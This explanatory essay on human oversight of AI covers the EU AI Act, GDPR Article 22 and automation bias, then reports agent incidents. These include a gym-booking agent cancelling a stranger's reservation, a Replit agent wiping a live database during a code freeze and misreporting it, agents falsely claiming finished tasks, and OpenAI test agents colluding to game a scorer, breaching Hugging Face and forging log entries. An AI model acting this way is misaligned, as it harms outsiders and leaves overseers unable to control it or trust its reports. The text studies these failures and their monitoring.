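| Two reviewers who judge independently | 4 | 729 |
| Two reviewers, the second copying the first | 20 | 810 |

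Independent reviewers cut the number of people wrongly identified by four-fifths, but they also lose 81 more correct identifications. That tradeoff is probably good when police may arrest the person identified, but it looks worse when the system is searching for a missing child. A reviewer who copies a colleague's decision adds expense without any benefit.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most systems in the listed areas, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law adopted in 2026, postponed them. They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

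### How Article 22 of the GDPR differs

An older EU rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, the data protection law in effect since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the person has explicitly consented, or where a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome.

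Article 22 protects the person affected by a decision, while Article 14 sets requirements for the system and the people who run it. Article 22 applies only if no human took part in the decision. A bank could try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve" on every refusal, but European data protection authorities have said that token involvement doesn't count and that the person must have the authority to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

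The two rules would apply differently to Robodebt. The AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Averaging a year's income would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, whereas a learning system that reclaimed benefits would count as high-risk even if it did no more harm. Article 22 is not limited to AI systems, and it would probably have covered the debts of people who never replied, since no human decided those cases and no law authorised the averaging.

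### Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, argues that rules requiring human oversight are based on a mistaken view of what people can do. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without a human, as the GDPR does. Others require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm, or that human involvement be "meaningful", which can mean that overseers must understand the system.

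Green argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies assign to them. They defer to wrong advice, overrule good advice and struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, and explanations of its output do not reliably help. Green concludes that requiring a human overseer who doesn't catch errors makes a flawed algorithm look safe when it isn't. An agency can then adopt a tool it could not have defended on its merits, and blame the official overseeing it when something goes wrong.

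The evidence from bail courts mostly supports the empirical step, but "unable" is too strong as a general claim. A minority of judges improved on the algorithm by overriding it, and the Swedish radiologists did well while dismissing most of the AI's highest-risk flags. Still, the evidence shows that oversight can't be assumed to work just because a policy requires it.

### An experiment on biased recommendations

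Discrimination is one of the main things that overseers are supposed to prevent. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a report by the European Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, describes an online experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some participants received recommendations from a fair AI, and others from one that discriminated.

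The participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, but the participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In later interviews, professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

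A hypothetical case shows why overriding at the same rate achieves so little. An AI recommends 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women. Overseers reverse one recommendation in ten, without regard to whether it was fair. They then hire 58 men and 42 women. In general, if they reverse a share r of all recommendations:

Gap after review = gap before review × (1 − 2r)

The overseers have narrowed the gap from 20 to 16 only by adding randomness, and have rejected some people whom the AI rightly recommended. To remove the discrimination they would have to recognise it, which is very hard to do from single files, because a woman's rejection may look reasonable by itself and the pattern appears only across hundreds of cases. A statistician with access to the records could find the pattern in an afternoon, but Article 14 is mostly about the person who reviews individual cases.

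The experiment has limits. No real applicant got or lost a job, and a recruiter who works with the same system for a year might come to notice patterns in its output, or might equally stop checking it.

### Better training, proof in advance and institutions

One reply to Green is that overseers need better training. Specific training, like the coaching at the clinics in Nairobi, can help. General instruction about AI seems to help less, since wrong answers misled the doctors in Pakistan even after they had taken a course. So the duty to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias may not work well, because people can know about a bias and still have it.

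Green prefers to shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could go ahead. Robodebt's designers would have had trouble meeting this standard, because they launched the full system without properly evaluating their pilots.

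Testing whether oversight works can be inexpensive. Airports already test X-ray screeners by inserting fake images of weapons. A benefits agency could likewise plant 100 recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many its officials catch. If they caught 60, the true rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to tell useful oversight from a formality. The agency should also plant correct recommendations, since officials who reject everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but it does not require anyone to measure whether they can.

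Defenders of the AI Act can answer that the overseer is only one safeguard among several, since providers must also manage risks, meet accuracy standards and assess their systems before selling them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, are less confident in these safeguards. They point out that the Act leaves much to companies' discretion and to standards that industry helps to write, and that regulators lack money and technical expertise.

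Robodebt is a fairly strong warning that institutional oversight can also fail. The Ombudsman was an independent institution that could have looked beyond single cases, but its report gave the scheme the same legitimacy that Green fears individual overseers will provide. It depended on the department for information, and officials withheld the most important part. Institutional oversight can work only if the institution can obtain documents and test the system itself, and if someone acts on its findings.

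Green's evidence doesn't weaken the argument that somebody should be accountable for a decision, whether or not that makes the decision more accurate. But this argument supports a right to contact an official afterwards more than a requirement that an official monitor the system as it runs.

### Why language-model agents strain these rules

Lawmakers wrote Article 14 mainly for systems that produce one output at a time, such as a score or a match, which a person can consider before acting. A language-model agent acts on its own intermediate results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes overseers who must follow the agent's plans, choice of tools and reasoning text, all of which it generates faster than anyone can read. Agents often stop to ask permission, but users who see the same request repeatedly begin to approve it without paying attention.

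Length alone makes the overseer's task harder. If each step has a chance e of being harmful and the overseer catches a share c of harmful steps, then over n steps:

Chance that at least one harmful step gets through = 1 − (1 − e × (1 − c))^n

The table assumes, for illustration, that 1% of steps are harmful and that errors are independent.

| Steps in the task | No overseer | Overseer who catches 60% |
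|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4% |
| 50 | 39% | 18% |
| 500 | 99% | 87% |

An overseer who more than halves the risk in a short task makes only a modest difference in a very long one, even if they stay as alert at step 500 as they were at the start, which most people won't do.

Some of the steps are also irreversible. An official can cancel a false debt and refund the money, but an overseer cannot recall private data that an agent has published or restore a deleted file that had no backup. The power to "reverse" an output does not help in these cases, so the overseer has to intervene before the agent acts. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage. If it is moving a company's customer records, an abrupt halt may leave them split between two systems, so the "safe state" that Article 14 requires has to be planned for each kind of task.

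Several agents may work in a chain, with one planning, another carrying out the plan and a third checking the result. An agent may fail to pass on information that the next one needs, and Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes give misleading reports of what they did. The human at the end then reviews a summary based on other summaries. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could also harm future models, because developers train models on human feedback. Their paper is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own boredom, but Bainbridge's work on process plants gives reason to expect the same. The remedies they propose include deliberate pauses at important steps and rotating overseers before they tire.

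The law may not cover many of these agents. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, because that depends largely on the intended use. A general office assistant has no single intended use. If an employer tells it to sort job applications, it is doing high-risk work that its provider may never have planned for. Responsibility is then divided among the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent and the employer, and it may be that none of them knows enough to oversee the whole system. The Act places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risks. But those duties apply to the model, and much of the risk depends on what an agent can access with the passwords and tools it is given.

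### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" for the agreement. People should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept out of the hands of bad actors.

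The guardrail on human intervention largely repeats Article 14 but isn't limited to a list of high-risk uses. Reporting and independent checks would add more, at least outside the EU. Both are forms of institutional oversight and would apply to the developer, which knows far more about a model than a clerk or a recruiter does. They also depend on each other, since independent experts who rely on whatever a company chooses to tell them would be in the same position as the Ombudsman in 2017.

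Burnham also worried about AI systems that build their successors with little or no human involvement, a danger that an overseer at a screen could do nothing about. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had written to him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. If the institute is right, a legal duty to keep control could demand something that nobody yet knows how to do. Regulators would then have to choose between accepting weaker control and delaying the systems and any benefits they would bring.

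The compact is still a proposal. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes members will sign the compact at a summit that November, a few weeks before Article 14 begins to apply. The institute is to publish draft standards for discussion before then. Britain has put this agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so for now no domestic statute supports the proposal. The announcement mentions no penalties. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, may not sign. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

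## AI agents acting for ordinary users and firms

The EU's AI Act calls for overseers with training and the authority to step in. When someone runs a language-model agent at home or in a small firm, the overseer is usually the person who wanted the job done, and that person may not be watching. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the news agency Anadolu that the defining feature of these agents is that they keep working after the human steps away, even to sleep. This saves a lot of time, but the user may learn of a mistake too late to undo it.

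### How a language-model agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. People turn one into an agent by giving it instructions and access to tools such as web search, as PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* explains. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe the result as a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes what happened and starts again. A program called the harness runs the loop. If a user asks for a place in Thursday's gym class, it might go like this:

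1. The model receives the goal and a list of tools, and produces a plan that begins with looking up the timetable.
2. It writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the details the tool needs. Here the call requests Thursday's classes from the gym's booking system.
3. The harness sends the request and adds the reply to the text that the model reads. The reply shows that the class is full.
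4. The model produces a next step based on the reply, such as joining the waiting list, and the loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished.

The harness can also pause before certain tool calls and ask the user for approval.

Users normally give an agent permission to use a tool without specifying what it may use the tool for. A user who lets an agent send requests to a booking system has allowed every request the system will accept. The command that cancels the user's booking may cancel a stranger's if the agent enters a different booking number. Users rarely forbid this in their instructions, because a human assistant would not need to be told.

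Stuart Russell, who wrote *Human Compatible*, told PBS that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions their instructions did not explicitly outline. That covers nearly everything an agent does, since people use agents to avoid spelling out each step. It seems more useful to ask whether the user would have objected to an action if they had known about it.

Training may add to the problem. Reid and colleagues credit much of the recent progress in agents to reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the result. Unless the check also covers side effects, an agent earns the same reward whether or not it causes harm in reaching the result.

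### The gym waiting list

ABC News in Australia reported on 10 August 2026 that an agent had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. The AI Incident Database entry *Andrew Bird* dates the event to 30 April and names the user, who works in the AI industry. His agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to tools, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent first found that it could book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent found that it could cancel other people's reservations and tested this on the person in first place. The cancellation worked, and Bird moved up to third. He asked the agent to put the person back, but it could not. Bird then had it write a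 report alerting the gym to the flaw, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC article.

The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the booking software did not check whether a cancelled booking belonged to the person cancelling it. Anyone with some technical skill could have cancelled a stranger's booking, but few people would go to such trouble for a gym class, and an agent lets them search for a loophole with little effort.

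The details come largely from Bird's own account. He has deleted the blog post in which he described the incident and declined a BBC interview. But the mechanism is plausible, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, took the report seriously enough to respond the next day.

ASD (2026) described the case as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with the user's intention. That description fits the outcome, though Bird had only asked a question. The agent could have described the flaw without using it, but it tested its answer on the real waiting list.

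ASD advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review and approve their actions. Sticking to low-risk tasks would not have helped Bird, because booking a gym class looks very low-risk. The risk came from what the booking system let the agent do. An approval request before the cancellation could have prevented the harm if it made clear whose booking the agent was about to cancel.

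Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told Anadolu that the gym case was "a perfect example" of an AI doing what someone wants in a way they didn't want, and compared it to the genie of folklore. Samuel's objection that a machine has no will doesn't apply to this comparison, which is about wishes being granted too literally. Thickstun agreed that such agents pursue their objectives in unintended ways but warned against treating every incident as "rogue AI". He also suspects that AI companies benefit from the publicity when their systems do something alarming.

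### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should make no further changes. The agent still ran commands that wiped the live database, an event listed in AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems*. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent also generated a message wrongly stating that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

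The code freeze existed only as text that the model read. Like Knight Capital's account limit in 2012, it was not connected to anything that could enforce it. After the database incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. An agent without access to live data can't delete it, even if the model ignores its instructions. But the agent can't repair that data either, so a person has to do it or grant temporary access.

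### Harm to people who never chose the agent

Lemkin chose to use an experimental tool on his own project and bore most of the harm himself, whereas the person at the top of the gym's list had agreed to nothing and may never have learned why they lost their place. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that Bird told reporters he "didn't beat [himself] up about it", though he took it as a warning to use the agent responsibly.

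Users have less reason to supervise an agent when other people bear the harm. Suppose one in every 1,000 of an agent's actions costs the user $20 and strangers $200, and a user who reviews every action catches 60% of the harmful ones. On average, each review saves the user 1.2 cents and saves everyone, including the user, 13.2 cents. If a review takes 10 cents' worth of the user's time, the user gains by skipping it, even though it would be worthwhile for society.

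One remedy is to make users pay for the damage their agents do, which would give them a reason to review their agents' actions. But the victim would first have to find out that an agent was involved. A more dependable remedy is for the online service to refuse improper requests. The gym's software provider could have added the missing check once, protecting members from people as well as agents. ASD likewise urges organisations to look for such weaknesses, because agents may find and exploit them quickly and at scale.

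Reid and colleagues explain why a user's own precautions offer only limited protection. An organisation that governs every agent in a system can change any part of that system. When agents from several organisations interact under agreed rules, each organisation loses some of that control. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and other parties hold many of the necessary controls. Replit could fix its problem by changing its own product, but Bird had no such control over the gym's.

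### Why counts of incidents are not failure rates

The Loss of Control Observatory collects reports that people post on X about AI systems departing from their instructions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far that year, according to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a summary of its 28 August report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

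Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă*, a Romanian broadcaster's retelling of a Guardian article, describes AI systems that imitated their user's writing style, in effect approving their own actions. Others bypassed rules that required human approval.

The term "loss of control" is used broadly by the Observatory. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a paper that sets out the Observatory's method, defines scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. It also counts behaviour that resembles scheming or may lead to it, if a public transcript gives clear evidence. Many of these cases would not count as loss of control in the stricter sense, because the user could presumably still stop the system.

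Comparing July with June also exaggerates the trend, because June was unusually quiet. Excluding both months leaves 1,200 incidents, an average of 200 a month even if the total includes August.

More fundamentally, nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out. The number of recorded incidents depends on several things at once:

Recorded incidents = tasks × failure rate × share of failures that users notice × share of those that users post × share of posts that the Observatory finds

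If agents did 25% more tasks in July than in June and users became 55% more likely to post about a failure, the number of reported failures would rise by 94% with no change in the failure rate. Both increases are plausible, because more people were using agents and the break-in at Hugging Face that month drew attention to the subject. The count also leaves out failures that nobody posts about on X, including any successful deception, which the user doesn't notice.

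A stricter catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* from the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists only 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception. That share is not a failure rate either, because people are more likely to document striking cases. Both collections show that such behaviour occurs in ordinary use as well as in developers' tests.

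### Two weeks with six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed six OpenClaw agents in a laboratory to learn how they fail. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual computer, persistent memory, access to a chat server and, usually, an email account. The agents could run any command on their computers and edit their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes as ordinary users would and sometimes deliberately trying to make them fail.

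The paper describes eleven cases of failure, which include several kinds of harm:

- agents obeyed people who were not their owners
- they disclosed private information
- they damaged the systems they ran on, or wasted computing resources in endless loops
- they passed unsafe practices on to one another
- they spread damaging claims about people to other agents

In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without reliably checking that the secret was gone. An owner who supervised by reading the agents' reports would have missed such failures.

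The paper also describes five situations in which agents held firm, for instance by refusing improper requests. Its design suits a search for weaknesses, since one example proves that a weakness exists, but it can't show how common such weaknesses are. The agents had wider access than a careful owner would give them. The paper also didn't compare them with human assistants, who sometimes fall for impostors too.

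Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how little the agents did on their own. Even when told to act independently, they tended to ask for detailed instructions, although faulty scheduling software may explain part of this. Yet they did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and should be handed to a person. An owner might therefore answer many unnecessary questions and still not be told when an agent needs a person to take over.

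### What an approval rate can show

Needless questions also wear out the person who answers them. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. Whether this rate reflects inattention depends on how many of the requests deserved approval.

Two users who each get 1,000 requests, 70 of them harmful, can both approve 93% and still differ in how many harmful requests they stop. A careful user rejects exactly those 70. A careless user who rejects 70 at random stops only about five harmful ones.

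Experienced users supervise agents differently from beginners. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. This could be a sensible use of attention, or growing complacency that the interruptions partly offset, and the figures don't show which. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the product before becoming experienced users.

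### How tired approval could shape future agents

Mitchell and colleagues take the pessimistic view that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. People who hand over demanding work have fewer occasions to look for evidence and question an answer. Developers come to assume that an agent will follow its stated plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Users also have conflicting roles, since they want the task finished but are supposed to be the ones who hold it up.

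Training could make the problem worse. Companies train models on human feedback and often judge agents by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users object. A tired user quickly approves a plan that reads smoothly. If the company counts that approval as a success, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Users of the next model then have even less reason to think before approving.

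A small example shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose alert users approve 85% of detailed plans and 60% of smooth but vague ones, while tired users approve 70% of the detailed plans and 95% of the vague ones. If t is the share of users who are tired, then:

Advantage of vague plans = t × (95 − 70) − (1 − t) × (85 − 60) = 50t − 25 percentage points

Training agents on users' approvals favours detailed plans while fewer than half of users are tired, and vague plans once more than half are. If vague plans then make users even less attentive, the share of inattentive users keeps growing.

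Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as potential, and nobody has yet observed all of it. The best evidence for part of it is that users prefer and trust models that flatter them. The loop is weaker where training relies on results that a computer can check, as much agent training now does. Human approval matters more for work that a computer can't check, where a tired reviewer may be the only safeguard.

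### Fewer approvals, planted errors and practice

The paper's first remedy is to use human attention sparingly. Developers can specify what an agent may do without asking, let software check whatever does not require judgement, and have the agent group related changes for review once they are finished. At high-stakes moments, the agent's interface can show the reviewer a question, such as what assumption the approval rests on, or several options to choose between.

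Organisations can also test their overseers by planting errors. A benefits agency, for example, could insert false recommendations among the real ones. Overseers who miss an error can be given a break, a different task or more training. Planted errors would also help distinguish the careful user from the careless one in the example above. A less intrusive method is to watch for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. They also want people to do the underlying work regularly without AI, to preserve their skills.

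Most of these measures need an employer to carry them out. A company can rotate its reviewers and bar them from approving actions that benefit them, but Bird was the customer, the beneficiary and the overseer at once. For people like him, the protections have to be built into the product. Sellers may hesitate to add them, because early evidence suggests that users like a system less when its design reduces their reliance on the AI.

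### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and because agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They seem to dismiss adaptation too quickly. Clinicians in Nairobi appeared to learn from an AI tool that commented on their drafts, and Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill after they stopped using AI for colonoscopies. The paper cites brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a language model, but these are weak evidence about supervision. Adaptation may well depend on whether the product gives people useful feedback on their decisions.

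Others expect better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since several of their own remedies are tools. However, an explanation helps only someone who reads it critically, and it can be wrong or make people trust the agent too much. Better displays also won't relieve the fatigue of someone who has been approving requests for six hours.

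The most ambitious objection is that alignment will make oversight unnecessary, because agents will share their users' goals. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on the preferences of tired users could reward the wrong behaviour. They add that users' needs conflict. The gym case supports this last point, because an agent perfectly aligned with Bird would still have been a problem for everyone ahead of him in the queue.

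### What constant approval would cost

Agents have become much more useful in the past year. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects that clients had paid for at least as well as the human professional did. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

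More than half of the projects still fall short, so somebody has to check the finished work. Suppose a firm gives an agent 100 projects that would each take a professional eight hours, and checking each result takes one hour. About 41 results would be good enough, which would save 328 hours of work, and the checks would take 100 hours. At the 2025 success rate, the firm would have saved 20 hours, and the checks would still have taken 100.

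The table adds approvals during the work, assuming 400 steps per project, 15 seconds for a quick approval and two minutes for a careful one.

| Supervision of each project | Hours of supervision per 100 projects | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Final check only | 100 | 228 |
| Final check and 10 careful approvals | 133 | 195 |
| Final check and 400 quick approvals | 267 | 61 |
| Final check and 400 careful approvals | 1,433 | −1,105 |

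Approving every step at a glance eliminates nearly three-quarters of the firm's gain from using the agent, and such inattentive approvals may catch very little. Carefully approving every step takes longer than doing the work without the agent. The agent also has to wait for each answer, so the firm can't leave it running overnight.

Ten careful approvals per project take little time, and they are worthwhile if they cover steps that are irreversible or affect other people. Such a step was easy to identify in the Replit case, because a command that deletes a live database is recognizably irreversible. The gym case is harder, because a request to cancel a stranger's booking may look much like a request to cancel one's own. To request Bird's approval at the right moment, the harness would have had to check whose booking it was, which the gym's own software had failed to do.

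## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, hundreds of language-model agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Like the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking, they harmed outsiders while trying to complete a task. The gym user noticed at once, but OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents were responsible.

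### A hacking test with tasks that no model had solved

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. In each task, the agent has to use a particular flaw to reach a hidden piece of text called a flag. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need before release. The agents in the attack ran on two models. About 95% used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

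The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched communicated through an improvised message board on a shared internal service. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and once it was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they took no payment from OpenAI.

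Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But they assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they searched Hugging Face's systems for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

The missing check also raises doubt about the test scores. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks, or about 270 to 360, are impossible to solve in the intended way. Yet only 198 tasks had never produced a correct answer. Either the estimate is too high, or models had passed at least 70 tasks in a way the test was not meant to reward.

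Some agents refused to take part and called the activity unethical in their reasoning. Another agent noted in its reasoning that Hugging Face was outside its task, and paused. When a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took the message as permission and went ahead. As in the flash crash of 2010, machines reacting to one another did something that testing a single machine would not have revealed. The agents also divided up the work, and Wijk and colleagues think they achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have.

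The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models, according to Scientific American. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys.

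### What OpenAI's staff saw beforehand

People at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem well before July. The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents online without permission | Did not alert the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | An alert, which they traced to agents using the board and moving through the network | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
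| 5 July | A crashed internal service that agents had taken over | Repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Investigated, began stopping the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

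The repair in early July wiped the message board, but the leaders in charge did not know the board existed or why it mattered. If they had known, they might have expected the agents to build another one, as the agents did on 8 July.

The decision of 27 June is harder to excuse, because the staff had already confirmed that the alert was real. Perhaps signs of hacking seemed normal in a hacking test. Whoever is on call also has to weigh a certain delay against an uncertain disaster:

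Pause if: chance of serious harm × cost of that harm > cost of the pause

If a pause costs $50,000 and an escape costs $10 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above 0.5%. Few people could tell a 0.5% chance from a 0.1% chance in the middle of the night. Colleagues will also notice an unnecessary pause, but not that a pause prevented an escape.

OpenAI now expects staff to respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity by default, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A pause in June would have been much less disruptive than what followed. OpenAI halted some training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

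### The monitoring that was not running

OpenAI already had software that scans a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem, for signs of misbehaviour. It monitored many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring by studying this incident.

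OpenAI had also run the test without the safeguards it uses in its public products. It had good reason to omit some, because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well a model can hack. But a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm would not change the score, so the test's purpose can't justify omitting one. In later experiments, OpenAI found that adding the public product's instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.

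A human could have intervened if an alarm had sounded, because the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to control over several groups of machines. That is fast for a break-in but far slower than the flash crash, in which seconds mattered. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also blames inadequate monitoring for the fact that OpenAI did not know for a week what its agents had done.

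Monitoring works only if the records are accurate. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. All the false entries they found were small experiments, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer, not people. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This appears to conflict with the false entries in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received, unless the two reports refer to different logs.

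The investigation shows how hard it is for people to review this much agent activity. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do most of the reading. They caught it making mistakes and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The broad facts are fairly secure, since OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700 attackers (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026), but the account of the agents' motives is less certain.

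### The UN panel's three conditions

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, in August 2025. The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, was about the incident. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, summarised the argument in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). He said researchers had long warned that loss of control could result from a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now occurred together in a real system.

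In this case, the misaligned goal was to fool the scorer. The agents were capable enough to find unknown security flaws, and their environment was permissive because they had access to a shared service and nobody was watching them. The conditions are related, because a barrier that stops a weak agent may not stop a stronger one. An environment can therefore become permissive as agents become more capable, even if nobody changes it.

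The brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error. Greater competence usually reduces errors caused by a lack of knowledge, but it can make the problem worse when a system is pursuing the wrong goal.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing. The panel does not treat this uncertainty as a reason to think that people will stay in control. By the usual definition of loss of control, which the panel shares, OpenAI lost control of its agents for several days. It regained control once it knew what was happening, because no agent managed to prevent the shutdown.

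### A failure of ordinary security

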